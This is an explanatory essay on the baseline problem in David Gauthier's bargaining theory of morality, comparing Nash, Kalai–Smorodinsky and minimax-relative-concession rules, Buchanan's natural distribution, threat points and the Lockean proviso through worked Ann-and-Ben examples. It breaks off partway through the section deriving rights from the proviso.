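# The baseline problem in Gauthier's bargaining theory of morality and in AI preference aggregation

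## Bargaining theory and Gauthier's attempt to derive morality from it

The baseline problem arises for theories that treat moral rules as the terms of a bargain. What people will agree to depends partly on where they start. Someone who does well alone, or who has already taken what others made, has less need of a deal than the others and can hold out for better terms. A bargaining theory of morality therefore has to specify a baseline, the starting point from which each party's gains from agreement are measured. If choosing the baseline requires a judgement about fairness, the theory assumes some of the morality it is meant to derive.

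The problem is sharpest in the work of the philosopher David Gauthier. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argued that people concerned only with their own ends would accept moral constraints as the outcome of an ideal bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* ranks this as the most complete and influential contemporary theory in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, which grounds moral norms in agreement among self-interested people. A similar question comes up in artificial intelligence, where some researchers propose to decide what a system should aim at by imagining a bargain among the people it affects.

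### What Gauthier wanted to show

Gauthier stated the aim most plainly in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979), some years before the book. He imagines greedily taking the largest piece of cake. When someone complains that this isn't fair, he agrees, but replies that he wanted cake and got it. The question is whether anyone can give the greedy man a reason to hold back that appeals only to what he already wants.

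Gauthier rejects two quick replies. The first is that the greedy man really prefers, deep down, to consider others. This stretches the word "prefer" to fit morality, which makes the theory of rational choice a branch of ethics, so it can no longer support ethics from outside. The second is that a reason for one person must be a reason for everybody, so each of us has to weigh all preferences alike. Gauthier holds that every defence of this view makes a moral appeal, open or hidden, though he admits to saying so dogmatically. He assumes only that a person acts rationally in so far as she tries to maximise her expected utility, where utility measures her own preferences. "I neither need, nor will accept, any stronger premiss," he writes.

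In the 1986 book, Gauthier refines the measure slightly by counting only considered preferences, which a person expresses in her attitudes as well as her behaviour and which rest on experience and reflection. She need not be selfish in the everyday sense. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, lectures that led up to the book, Gauthier (1983) lets people value whatever they please, provided that their values do not simply depend on the interests of others.

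When such people interact, they can all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In an example from the lectures, ten people can each pay $5 towards a public good, and each payment gives every one of the ten a benefit worth $1. If all of them pay, each receives $10 of benefit for $5. But if n of the others pay, a person who also pays gains n + 1 − 5, or n − 4 dollars, while a person who keeps her money gains n dollars. She does better by keeping it, whatever n is. Everyone reasons the same way, so nobody pays and nobody gains anything.

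The result is a Nash equilibrium, since each person's choice is the best reply to the others' choices. But it is not Pareto-optimal, since another outcome would be better for everyone involved. In a perfectly competitive market, the equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal, and Gauthier thought that people in such a market would not need morality. Without perfect competition, they can all gain by accepting limits on how they pursue their own advantage. Gauthier looked for the content of morality, or at least of justice, in those limits.

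An agreement to pay would solve the problem for all ten, but it raises three questions. First, how should they divide the gains, given that many agreements would leave everyone better off? Second, why should anyone comply who could enjoy the benefit without paying? Third, where does the bargaining start, since gains must be measured against something? Gauthier answers the first two questions in his 1979 paper and mostly sets the third aside. He attempts all three in his 1986 book.

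That last question would hardly come up if the bargainers did not know who they were. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls had people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", unaware of their talents and their place in society. Gauthier observes that people in that position have nothing to bargain with, and that any one of them could choose for all. His own bargainers know their abilities and interests. In the 1983 lectures he idealises them by removing whatever advantages the existing society has given them and having an ideally rational self stand in for each, so that skill at haggling makes no difference. But they still bring their unequal natural assets to the bargain.

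### The bargaining problem

In bargaining theory, a bargaining problem consists of the set of utility combinations that the parties could agree on, together with a disagreement point. Utility is a number assigned to each outcome so that a rational person, faced with risks as well as certainties, chooses as if maximizing its expected value. Like temperature, it has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. It therefore means nothing that one person's number is bigger than another's, and a bargaining rule should pick the same deal if we change the zero or unit of someone's scale.

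With two parties, each possible deal is a point (u₁, u₂) giving the parties' utilities, and these points make up the feasible set. On the Pareto frontier, the set's outer edge, neither party can gain unless the other loses. Economists usually interpret the disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), as what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The cooperative surplus is what agreement makes available beyond the baseline.

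Gauthier's lectures treat the choice of a morality as a bargaining problem. Each person assigns a value to every principle that people might live by, including egoism. An acceptable principle must give everyone more than general egoism would, so general egoism serves as the disagreement point.

Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, note that Nash's theory treats only the shape of the feasible set and the utilities of the status quo as relevant. Who made the goods, who needs them and who deserves them can affect the result only through those two inputs. Someone who accepts a bargaining theory's rule of division but suspects that the theory contains a moral assumption can therefore look for it in how the feasible set and the status quo are specified.

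### Dividing the gains

John Nash, the mathematician who gave the problem this form in 1950, proposed choosing the feasible point that makes the product of the parties' gains as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash justified maximizing the product of the parties' utility gains by listing properties that a solution ought to have and proving that only this one has them all, not by arguing that it looked fair. The economist Ken Binmore describes these properties in *Gauthier and Nash* (1988), a paper written partly against Gauthier. In his account, the deal must lie on the Pareto frontier, treat the parties alike where the problem supplies no ground for telling them apart, and stay the same when someone recalibrates a utility scale. And if the parties would choose a certain point from a large set, they must still choose it after some of the other points are removed. The proof depends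 most on this last condition, the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which has also drawn most of the criticism.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two parties. Under their rule, each party receives the same fraction of the greatest gain she could make if the other got only the baseline. They replaced the independence condition with a requirement that Nash's rule can violate: if the feasible set expands so that Ben can have more at every level of Ann's utility, while Ann's own range stays the same, Ben must not end up worse off.

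Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, starts from claims. Each person begins by claiming the most she could have while everyone else still gets at least the baseline. These claims clash, so people must give ground, and he measures how much ground by a proportion:

relative concession = (best claim − outcome) ÷ (best claim − baseline)

A person's relative concession is the difference between her claim and what she gets, divided by the difference between her claim and her baseline. It is 0 if she gets her whole claim and 1 if she gets nothing beyond the baseline. Both differences are measured on her own utility scale, so the scale's arbitrary zero and unit cancel, and one can compare different people's concessions without comparing their utilities. Gauthier's rule is to choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) notes in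 *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* that, in larger groups, people also may not claim part of a surplus they did not help to create.

Gauthier's 1979 argument for the rule starts from the fact that any agreement requires somebody to concede at least the minimax amount. Since everyone is equally rational, if conceding that much were irrational for one person, it would be irrational for all, and they would forgo a deal that benefits each of them. So each person should be willing to concede that much, and nobody has reason to concede more. Gauthier also held that the outcome is fair. A person's relative concession and relative benefit add up to one, so minimizing the largest relative concession also maximizes the smallest relative benefit, and on his account nobody then profits at another's expense.

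An example shows how these rules treat the baseline. Ann and Ben can divide 100 units of some good if they agree. Each person's utility rises linearly with the units they receive, so units can stand in for utilities. Ann's baseline is a and Ben's is b, where a + b is less than 100. If Ann receives x, Ben receives 100 − x.

Nash's rule maximises (x − a)(100 − x − b). The two gains add up to 100 − a − b whatever x is, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Setting x − a equal to 100 − x − b gives

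x = 50 + (a − b)/2

Under Gauthier's rule, Ann can claim at most 100 − b and Ben at most 100 − a. Ann's relative concession is then (100 − b − x)/(100 − a − b), and Ben's is (x − a)/(100 − a − b). Raising x lowers her concession and raises his, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives the same x. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalises the fraction of their greatest possible gain that each party receives. That gain is 100 − a − b for both, so this rule also gives the same x.

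With baselines of (0, 0), Ann and Ben get 50 each. With (20, 0), the surplus is 80 and each gains 40, so Ann gets 60 and Ben gets 40. Ann claimed 100 and Ben claimed 80, so each gave up 40 of the 80 units between their claim and their baseline. If Ben's baseline also rises to 20, they get 50 each again, because only the difference between the baselines matters. Raising Ann's baseline by one unit gives her half a unit more in the final deal, and so does lowering Ben's by one unit, which is why threats have a place in bargaining theory.

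The rules give different results when the frontier is not a straight line. Let both baselines be 0, and suppose that Ben has no use for more than 50 units. Nash's rule still gives each of them 50, because this limit rules out only deals that the rule would not have selected anyway. Minimax relative concession gives Ann about 67 and Ben about 33. Ann can claim at most 100 and Ben at most 50, so each concedes a third of that claim. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same division here, and Binmore classes Gauthier's principles as leading to a version of that rule.

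Binmore argues that a bargaining problem has no determinate answer without a procedure for negotiating, so he rejects both Gauthier's rule and the way Gauthier looked for one. On his view, the theorist must describe the moves open to the parties and then work out what self-interested players would do. If both players name their demands at once and are slightly uncertain about which demands are compatible, the outcome is close to Nash's solution. A game devised by Hervé Moulin leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, but it needs an auction of probabilities and a referee to run lotteries, and Binmore asks who would set up such a game and what would make the players obey its rules. He also denies that Nash's solution has any ethical merit. He uses it to predict what self-interested people would settle for, regardless of whether anyone likes the result.

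Gauthier assumes that the bargainers have full information about each other, which rules out bluffing, and that all of them are set on reaching a deal. Uzan-Milofsky replies that some may have more to lose from cooperation than others, even though it yields a surplus. She adds that making a threat is not necessarily irrational, even if carrying it out would be. I don't think Gauthier's short 1979 argument withstands these objections. The bargainers' equal rationality may mean that they will all reason by the same principle, but it doesn't determine which one. By 2013, Gauthier had stopped treating the matter as a bargain among maximisers.

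The dispute over rules does not settle the baseline, because each rule takes a and b as given.

### Keeping the agreement

Hobbes had raised the question of compliance in 1651 through a character he called the Fool, who asks why he should keep a covenant when he would gain by breaking it. Hobbes answered with a sovereign strong enough to punish. Gauthier wanted an answer that didn't depend on a sovereign, and he proposed constrained maximisation, a disposition to keep mutually beneficial agreements with people who share that disposition and to look after oneself with everyone else. A coin game from the 1983 lectures shows the reasoning. Two players each show heads or tails. Two heads pay $2 each and two tails pay $1 each, but if the coins differ, the player who showed heads loses $3 and the other wins $3. A straightforward maximiser always shows tails, so two of them make $1 each. Two constrained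 maximisers who recognise each other both show heads and make $2 each. But a constrained maximiser who trusts the wrong person loses $3, when showing tails would have earned her $1. Gauthier therefore assumes that people are "translucent", able to read one another's dispositions fairly well though not perfectly. To the objection that one could merely pretend to be trustworthy, he replies that pretence may fail or be too much of a strain, and that no argument shows it must always be the better policy. That doesn't show that it never is, and a gifted deceiver could still side with the Fool. Showing that a disposition is worth having also doesn't show that each act it leads to is rational. Gauthier closes this gap by judging acts by the disposition behind them.

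### Where the bargaining starts

In 1979 Gauthier took the baseline to be the outcome of no agreement, and he saw at once that this could justify killing and theft. He imagined two islands. The Purple People run a just and prosperous society, while the Green People have squandered their resources and are close to collapse. The Purples could wipe out the Greens without risk. One party among the Purples, the Hobbists, reasons that without an agreement their best course is to do so and take what the Greens have. Measured from that baseline, the Purples gain nothing by cooperating, so questions of justice do not arise.

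Gauthier thought that this would be wrong even if the Purples cared nothing for the Greens. But he wrote that to say so, he would need to constrain the baseline with something like the philosopher Robert Nozick's "Lockean proviso". In a footnote, he assigned the proviso to a separate kind of justice, concerned with acquisition, and left it as speculation. At this stage, then, he claimed to have derived a rule for dividing gains, but not the baseline from which they are measured.

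The 1986 book tries to incorporate that point into the theory. Gauthier rejects two candidates: the outcome of non-cooperative interaction, which the economist James Buchanan had used, and the threat point of the game theorist John Harsanyi. He instead uses an initial bargaining position, which covers what each person may bring to the negotiation once the proviso has ruled out making oneself better off by making others worse off. Uzan-Milofsky explains that this position is separate from what would happen without a deal because people might have reached the non-cooperative outcome by force, by fraud or by living off the efforts of others. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, compares the position to a knapsack that each person carries into the negotiation and whose contents nobody has bargained over.

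Gauthier's initial bargaining position is easy to confuse with the ordinary disagreement point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the initial bargaining position as the situation people return to if they make no contract, which fits the disagreement point better than Gauthier's 1986 version. The difference can change what Ann and Ben each receive, even with the same feasible set and rule of division. Suppose that Ben, working alone, can grow 20 units and Ann none, but that Ann is stronger and would seize his crop if the talks broke down. If the baseline is what would happen without a deal, it is (20, 0), and Ann gets 60 and Ben 40. If the seizure does not count, the baseline is (0, 20), and Ann gets 40 and Ben 60.

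### What would count as a derivation

One could argue that Ann should accept (0, 20) because the crop belongs to Ben or because robbery is unfair. Either argument would make the baseline morally loaded, meaning that it can be justified only by appeal to a moral judgement, such as one about what is fair or who is entitled to what. One could instead argue that Ben will not keep a deal made under threat of robbery, and that Ann would do better with a willing partner. If that is true and enough to persuade her, the same baseline rests on her own interests and is not morally loaded.

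So the test is how a premise is supported, not what it is about. Lehning remarks that assumptions about rights are, of course, moral assumptions. That may be true of Gauthier's, but a critic has to show that no argument from rationality and fact supports them. Uzan-Milofsky brings the charge against a different part of the theory. She argues that Gauthier's bargainers pursue mutual advantage even where it conflicts with their own, and that this change in how they reason already contains the impartiality the bargain was meant to produce.

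Gauthier's derivation succeeds if every premise, including the one that fixes the baseline, has adequate non-moral support, and if the result is recognisably a morality, with constraints that people have reason to respect even when they would benefit from breaking them. It fails if a premise relies on moral assumptions, or if no premise is moral but together they yield only what Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes contractarians who try to avoid both failures by arguing either that a fair starting point follows from rationality itself or that the agreement needs one, on strategic grounds, in order to work.

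Gauthier might also succeed only in part, by showing how rational people would divide the gains from a given baseline without showing that they must accept that baseline. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls the theory partial for a related reason, that it applies only to the surplus from cooperation. The part it leaves out is large for Ann and Ben, because the rule splits the surplus evenly and all the inequality in the final deal comes from the baseline. Ann's share is 50 + (a − b)/2 and Ben's is 50 − (a − b)/2, so the gap is a − b.

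## Threats and predation as starting points

Gauthier rejects two baselines that start from what people can do to one another. Buchanan's natural distribution is what each person would end up with if everyone produced, stole and defended as it suited them. The threat point is what each would end up with if everyone carried out the threat that most improves their bargaining position. Neither baseline requires a judgement about who owns what, so both appeal to someone who hopes to derive moral rules rather than assume them.

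### Buchanan's natural distribution

The simplest version of Buchanan's model has two people, A and B, and one scarce good that nobody has to produce. At the start of each period, A and B each receive some of the good, in fixed proportions. There is no law or property, so each can try to take what the other received, by strength, stealth or persuasion, and each has to guard what they hold. Both put more effort into taking and guarding until the burden of a little more effort would equal the benefit. The division at that point is the natural distribution, and it may be very different from the initial one.

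Both sides waste the effort they put into fighting. In Buchanan's example, A has a utility of 9 and B has a utility of 2 in the natural distribution. If both respect an agreed division, these rise to 19 and 7. Either would do better still by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so the compliance problem arises here too.

*Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), adds production. Two people who lived on separate islands now share one. Each has to hide and defend stores of food, and each may find it easier to take the other's stores than to produce more. How hard each fights depends on how hard the other does, and the natural distribution is the point where neither can do better by changing only their own behavior. One may be stronger, more productive, or luckier in their surroundings.

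The first contract between them is one of disarmament, in which both cut back on attack and defence. Neither has to accept the other's goods as rightfully owned. If one is much stronger, the contract may resemble slavery, with the weaker party agreeing to work for the stronger in return for something more than bare subsistence. Buchanan includes this case to keep his analysis general.

He has two reasons for starting here. A theory that derives a free society from an original equality can be refuted if people turn out not to be equal, so he wants one that works either way. He also wants to explain property, so he describes people only by their preferences, abilities and surroundings, since giving them goods would presuppose the rights he is trying to explain. On his account, the natural distribution is the only position that stands out before any contract. He regards the position John Locke's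 followers favour, in which everyone keeps what they produce, as one possible deal among many. Lehning notes that Gauthier reverses this order, so that people bring their rights to the bargain instead of getting them from it.

Buchanan admits that he may not have escaped all normative influences, but his baseline is plausibly free of moral assumptions. Gauthier himself used a similar one in 1979.

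### Nash's threat point

Nash's original theory took the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended it to cases where the parties can influence that point by making threats. Each party first commits itself to a threat. Then, knowing both threats, each names a demand. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for; otherwise both must carry out their threats, and the result is the disagreement point.

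The parties expect the second stage to end at the Nash bargaining solution, so they choose threats for their effect on it. Ann's share of the 100 units depends only on a − b, the gap between her baseline and Ben's, so she wants the threat that makes this gap as large as possible, and Ben wants the one that makes it as small as possible. Whatever one of them gains from a change in threats, the other loses. A threat can therefore help Ann even if carrying it out would leave her badly off, as long as it would hurt Ben more than it would hurt her.

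The argument for this baseline is that it accounts for bargaining power. If people can bind themselves to threats, a theorist who ignores those threats will be wrong about what they agree to. Harsanyi adopted Nash's approach, so Gauthier discusses the threat point under Harsanyi's name.

### Three baselines for Ann and Ben

Suppose that Ann and Ben can produce 100 units together, and that each can grow 30 alone. Ann is stronger. If they make no deal, she can raid Ben's field and take 20 units, using up 10 of her own, which leaves her with 40 and Ben with 10. She can also burn what she can't carry away, which uses up another 5 of her units and leaves Ben with nothing. Ben can't hurt Ann without losing at least as much as she does.

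| Baseline | Ann's baseline | Ben's baseline | Surplus | Ann's final share | Ben's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Predation (natural distribution) | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| Threats (threat point) | 35 | 0 | 65 | 67.5 | 32.5 |

As before, all three rules of division split the surplus equally. Counting the raid in the baseline moves 15 units from Ben to Ann, although she never raids him under the final agreement. Counting her threat to burn his crop moves another 2.5. Ann would be worse off burning the crop than raiding it, but the threat still gets her a better deal because Ben would lose 10 units from the burning and she would lose only 5.

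The example also shows why Buchanan cannot assume that people will settle on keeping what they produce, because Ann would get 30 that way and can get 40 by raiding. Buchanan allows for this by suggesting that some people may have to make one-sided transfers before everyone can agree on property. Lemieux (2014), in *Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory*, singles out this passage as intriguing or troubling. In the example, the transfer is hard to tell apart from protection money, since Ben would have to hand over at least 10 of his 30 units before Ann would respect his claim to the rest. He would gain by handing over anything less than 20.

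Gauthier objects that a fair procedure gives an impartial outcome only if it starts from an impartial position. Many people will agree that Ben's 35 units are not a fair share. *Providing for Rights*, an essay on Gauthier's book, presents a similar worry as a standard objection to bargaining from real-life starting points, since past predation can make it rational to accept an agreement that hardly anyone would call just. But Buchanan could accept this, because he never claimed that the outcome would be fair. Gauthier needs a reason to reject these baselines that doesn't depend on judging their results unfair.

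### Are threats idle?

Gauthier has such a reason for rejecting the threat point. If the talks failed, Ann would get 40 by raiding Ben but only 35 if she also burned his crop. She would therefore not burn it, and Ben, who can work this out, has no reason to give way. In a passage that Binmore quotes, Gauthier concludes that the most effective threats "prove to be idle".

The passage conflates two arguments. One is that the threats are purely hypothetical, because nobody ever carries them out. Binmore replies that rational bargainers in this theory always agree, so no threat is ever carried out, but what they agree to depends on what would have happened if they had not. Similarly, a chess player may keep her queen off a square because her opponent could capture it there, even though the capture never takes place.

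Binmore adds that Gauthier's argument would force game theorists to give up subgame-perfect equilibrium, a standard tool for deciding which threats are credible. This equilibrium requires each player's plan to be the best one at every point in the game, including points the players never reach. Gauthier's argument would also count against his own baseline, since people who reach agreement never have to fall back on it either.

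The other argument, about credibility, is much better, and Binmore accepts its principle. In his example, Adam makes a demand and Eve can only take what is left or get nothing. Eve might announce that she will refuse anything less than half. But once Adam has left her a little, she gains by accepting it, so he can ignore the announcement and take nearly everything. Binmore writes that announcing a commitment is not the same as making one, and that a theorist who relies on a threat has to explain why anyone would carry it out. He therefore doesn't use Nash's threat game in his own social contract theory, which starts from a different baseline. He objects more to how Gauthier dismisses threats than to the dismissal itself.

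Gauthier, however, cannot easily dismiss threats as not credible. If Ann can become a constrained maximiser, disposed to keep a promise even when breaking it would serve her better, it's hard to see why she couldn't also become disposed to carry out a threat even when doing so would leave her worse off. And if people are as translucent as Gauthier assumes, Ben could see that she meant the threat.

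Gauthier could answer that rational people would do well to give up threats altogether, because two people who carry out their threats both suffer, unlike two people who keep their promises, who both benefit. This is true if they expect to have to carry the threats out. But if Ann expects Ben to give in, she has no reason to give up a threat that raises her share from 65 to 67.5. If the talks have some chance p of failing whatever she does, the threat gains her 2.5 units with probability 1 − p and loses her 5 with probability p, so it is worth making as long as p is less than one third.

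Ben could try to protect himself by committing to ignore all threats. If Ann learns of this before she commits to a threat, she has no reason to make one. But if she has already committed to carrying one out, Ben does best to give in. The result depends on who commits first and whether the other finds out, and the principle of maximising utility doesn't favour Ben over Ann.

Threats may not even need special powers of commitment. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give Nash's reasoning a stronger justification and then apply it to two people who interact repeatedly and can make contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less problematic in this setting than in Nash's one-off game. Ann's case suggests one reason. If she and Ben farm side by side for years, she loses 5 units once by burning his crop, and she would recover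 them in two years from a deal that gave her 2.5 more units a year.

Even if Gauthier were right about threats, his argument would only move the baseline from (35, 0) to (40, 10) and raise Ben's share from 32.5 to 35. The raid would remain part of the baseline because it is not an idle threat: Ann would be better off raiding Ben than leaving him alone. To reach an equal division, Gauthier needs a different argument against the natural distribution. His main one is that exploited people would have no good reason to keep the resulting deal.

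### How an expected contract changes the natural distribution

Buchanan's baseline also has a problem separate from fairness. He assumes that people have already settled into the natural distribution when they begin to negotiate. Schmidt-Trenz (1989), in *The state of nature in the shadow of contract formation*, asks how they would behave if they expected the negotiation.

In his model, two people each divide six units of resources among production, attack and defence. To keep the problem manageable, he allows only nine ways of dividing them. Each unit spent on production yields one unit of goods, and an attack stronger than the other person's defence captures everything that person has produced. If both spent everything on production, they would have six units of goods each.

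Schmidt-Trenz first supposes that neither person has thought of cooperating. The game then has four plausible equilibria, and in all of them both people split their resources between production and attack. In the best of these, each ends up with only three units of goods.

He then supposes that both expect a contract that will divide the 12 units they could produce in peace, with Nash's rule determining the shares. By the same formula as for Ann and Ben, each person will get 6 units plus half the difference between their own baseline and the other's. Before the contract, each person now cares only about how much more they have than the other, so both spend everything on attack. Neither produces anything, and both have nothing until they sign. The contract still gives them 6 units each, because the model treats them alike. Schmidt-Trenz observes that their new starting position can be interpreted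 as a threat point.

The same would happen to Ann. If she expected to live on the proceeds of her raid, she would take her 40 units and leave the rest of Ben's crop alone. If she expected a bargain in which only the difference counts, she would burn the rest, and if she did so before the talks began, nobody could call the threat idle.

What people do in anarchy depends partly on the bargaining rule they expect, so one cannot first find the natural distribution and then apply a rule to it. This matters for Buchanan, who wanted to judge existing rights by asking what people could expect if they fell back into anarchy and negotiated again. Schmidt-Trenz concludes that the answer depends on the bargaining theory one chooses, and that a suitable theory might justify almost any set of rights.

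That conclusion is rather strong for such a small model. The two people are identical, and both are certain that a contract will follow. If they thought that anarchy might last, they would also care about having enough to eat, and they would probably keep producing something. But their behaviour would still depend partly on the deal they expected, so Buchanan's baseline isn't independent of the bargaining rule.

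### What utilities leave out

Even if the theorist could solve this problem and establish that the baseline for Ann and Ben is (40, 10), the baseline would not show how Ann and Ben came to have those amounts. In one valley, Ann has 40 units because she raids Ben. In another, she has 40 because she is a skilled farmer, Ben has 10 because he is an unskilled one, and neither takes the other's crop. If they can produce 100 units together in each valley, Nash's rule gives Ann 65 and Ben 35 in both.

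This applies to every bargaining rule that uses only the feasible set and the disagreement point. Binmore describes this restriction as an implicit axiom behind the ones Nash stated, and he notes that Harsanyi set other information aside as strategically irrelevant. The numbers (40, 10) don't show whether anyone used force, so no rule that obeys this restriction, however sophisticated, can treat theft differently from skill.

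Anyone who wants to treat the two valleys differently must therefore do it before applying the rule, normally by choosing a different d for each. One could set the baseline at (30, 30) in the valley with the raids and leave it at (40, 10) in the other. Ben would then get 50 units in the first valley and 35 in the second. But the reason for choosing different baselines has to come from outside the bargaining theory.

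This may not matter for Binmore, who uses the theory only to predict. If a thief and a farmer have the same alternatives to a deal, one may well expect them to strike the same deal. But it matters greatly if the bargain is supposed to determine what is just.

The economist John Roemer made a broader case against using bargaining theory for that purpose. In *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice*, Roemer (1986) concludes that principles of justice must take account of which goods people are dividing (the "names" of the goods, in his vocabulary), not only how much utility the goods produce. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon sets out the argument in a reply, *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (Scanlon 1986), and agrees with this conclusion and with most of Roemer's criticism of bargaining theory.

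Roemer works with a fuller description than a bargaining problem contains, one that specifies the number of goods, the amount of each, and how each person's utility depends on them, but not what the goods are. He proves that any rule satisfying a set of axioms meant to capture equality of resources must instead equalise people's welfare. He concludes that a theory of justice needs more information than his description contains, not that justice requires equal welfare.

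Scanlon doubts that a believer in equal resources should accept all of these axioms. One of them can require the same division of goods in two societies because the possible divisions have the same consequences for utility, even if the goods themselves are different. Scanlon thinks the most natural reason to accept this axiom is a belief that only utility matters to justice, which a believer in equal resources denies. Likewise, someone who insists that justice must treat the two valleys alike because their utilities are alike has already decided that it doesn't matter how Ann got her 40 units.

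Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* derives Nash's solution by replacing the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a widely accepted principle of distributive justice. Roughly, the principle ranks one outcome above another if it, or a version of it in which people have traded places, would be better for some and worse for none. This result may support Nash's rule as a fair way to divide the gains, but it doesn't address Ben's complaint, which is about the baseline from which the rule measures those gains.

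Roemer's critique shows that a theory of justice needs information that utilities leave out, but it does not prove that every baseline is morally loaded, because some of that information is plain fact. One can report that Ann took Ben's crop by force without making a moral judgement. The theorist may make one in deciding that what she took should not count. Scanlon thinks that one has to argue for any list of the goods and interests that matter to justice, and that the argument will appeal to further interests of the same kind. That is a reasonable way to argue about justice among people who already care about it, but Gauthier needs a reason that would also persuade Ann, who stands to lose 15 units if the baseline moves from (40, 10) to (30, 30).

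## The Lockean proviso: what it forbids and what it permits

Gauthier uses the Lockean proviso to move the baseline from (40, 10) to (30, 30). The proviso forbids Ann to make herself better off by making Ben worse off. It still permits some serious harms, and critics argue that it doesn't support the property rights Gauthier derives from it.

### From Locke to Gauthier

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), John Locke asked how anyone could come to own part of a world that belonged to everybody in common. He answered that people own their labour and acquire unowned things by mixing their labour with them, provided they waste nothing and leave "enough, and as good" for others. A man who takes a long drink from a river harms nobody, because the others still have a whole river.

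Taken literally, Locke's condition would prevent anyone from acquiring scarce goods, since whatever one person takes leaves less for the rest. Nozick, who named it the "Lockean proviso" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), read it more loosely, as meant to ensure that acquiring property does not worsen the situation of others. Someone who fences off a field leaves less land for her neighbours, but she may still come to own it if they are no worse off than they would have been without private property, perhaps because they can now buy her grain.

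Locke and Nozick applied the proviso to acquiring property. Gauthier extended it to everything that people do to one another before they reach an agreement, but he also weakened it. A flat ban on worsening anyone's situation would sometimes require people to worsen their own, which he thought too strong. His proviso therefore forbids making others worse off "except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own position". Someone who relies on this exception must keep the loss to others as small as possible.

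### The absence test

Gauthier measures "better" and "worse" by imagining that one of the parties is absent. Ann worsens Ben's situation if her action leaves him with less utility than he could have expected without her. She betters her own situation through interaction with him if she ends up with more than she could have expected without him. Gauthier's shorter statement of the proviso combines these comparisons and forbids anyone to better her own situation through interaction that worsens another's. He takes this to express the idea of not taking advantage.

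Ann's raid fails the test. It gives her 40 units and leaves Ben with 10, when each would have had 30 without the other.

Under this test, it doesn't matter what would happen if Ann and Ben met and failed to agree. Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, argues that it should. He agrees with Gauthier that people would be irrational to comply with a deal that made them worse off, but he thinks "worse off" should mean worse off than without an agreement. If failing to agree would lead to a raid, a deal that gave Ben 20 units would leave him 10 units better off by Viminitz's measure and 10 worse off by Gauthier's.

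The absence test also distinguishes worsening someone's situation from failing to improve it. If Ben is drowning and Ann walks past, he is no worse off than if she had been absent, so the proviso doesn't require her to pull him out.

The proviso also permits some active harm. In one of Gauthier's examples, two people fish the same river, and the one upstream dumps waste that kills many of the other's fish. The person downstream is worse off than he would be without the polluter. But she would have dumped her waste even if no one were downstream, and she gains nothing from his being there, so she doesn't violate the proviso. *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* (1992) quotes a passage in which Gauthier reaches the same verdict about a self-sufficient Columbus. Columbus worsens the natives' situation by putting more pressure on their land, but he is no better off than if he had found the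 land empty.

Gauthier's two statements of the proviso can give different results. If the polluter could just as easily have buried her waste, she didn't need to harm anyone to avoid worsening her own position, so the longer statement would forbid the pollution. *Providing for Rights* therefore calls that statement misleading and treats the shorter one as the clearest guide to what Gauthier means. It also objects that the exception doesn't require losses to be proportionate, since Ann may impose a huge loss on Ben to spare herself a trivial one, as long as no smaller loss to him would spare her.

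### Four steps from the proviso to rights

Gauthier derives rights from the proviso by assuming that people may do whatever it doesn't forbid. A person has an exclusive right to use a thing if her own use of it is permissible and anyone else's would violate the proviso. He applies this reasoning in four steps, which determine what people bring to the bargain.

Gauthier begins with people's own powers. *Providing for Rights* points out that Locke had only a theological argument for the claim that people own their bodies and their labour. Gauthier tries to derive it. If Ben were alone, he could use his own strength and skill, but not Ann's. So he doesn't better his situation through her when he uses his own powers in her presence. If she forced him to work for her, she would gain something she could not have without him, and he would lose the use of his powers for his own purposes. Gauthier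 concludes that each person has an exclusive right to use his or her own body and mind.

This argument assumes that Ann can't use Ben's powers without interfering with his own use of them. *Providing for Rights* offers the counterexample of a doctor who drugs people at night, puts them to work in his laboratory and returns them rested and unaware. Gauthier could reply that the doctor makes his victims worse off, because he measures better and worse by people's preferences and they would prefer not to be used this way. But then one person's preferences can restrict what another may do with his own powers. Suppose two farmers share a valley, and each would most like to outdo a rival and would least like a rival to outdo him. The better farmer gains from the other's presence and the worse farmer loses, so the better one violates the proviso simply by farming well. To use his skills fully, he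 would have to compensate his rival, who would enter the bargain with an unearned advantage.

Gauthier excludes such cases by assuming that people take no interest in one another's interests. The essay replies that even people who care only about their own gain have reason to care about their relative position, because those with more wealth or strength than their competitors are more likely to gain in future. That seems right, but it gives people a reason to want to be stronger than their rivals only as a means to future gain. The example of the farmers needs people who want to beat their rivals for its own sake, which is more troublesome for Gauthier.

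Gauthier next extends the right to the effects of one's labour. A farmer cultivates a plot, intending to eat what he grows. He gains nothing through anyone else, so he doesn't violate the proviso, even if another person would otherwise have used the plot. Someone who seizes his crop does violate it, because she gains from his work and leaves him worse off than if she had been absent. But she may take the crop if she compensates him for both his effort and the use he had planned. Suppose the crop is worth 30 to him, and he could charge her 40 if she needed his permission. At this stage she owes him only 30. Gauthier calls this "full compensation", as opposed to "market compensation".

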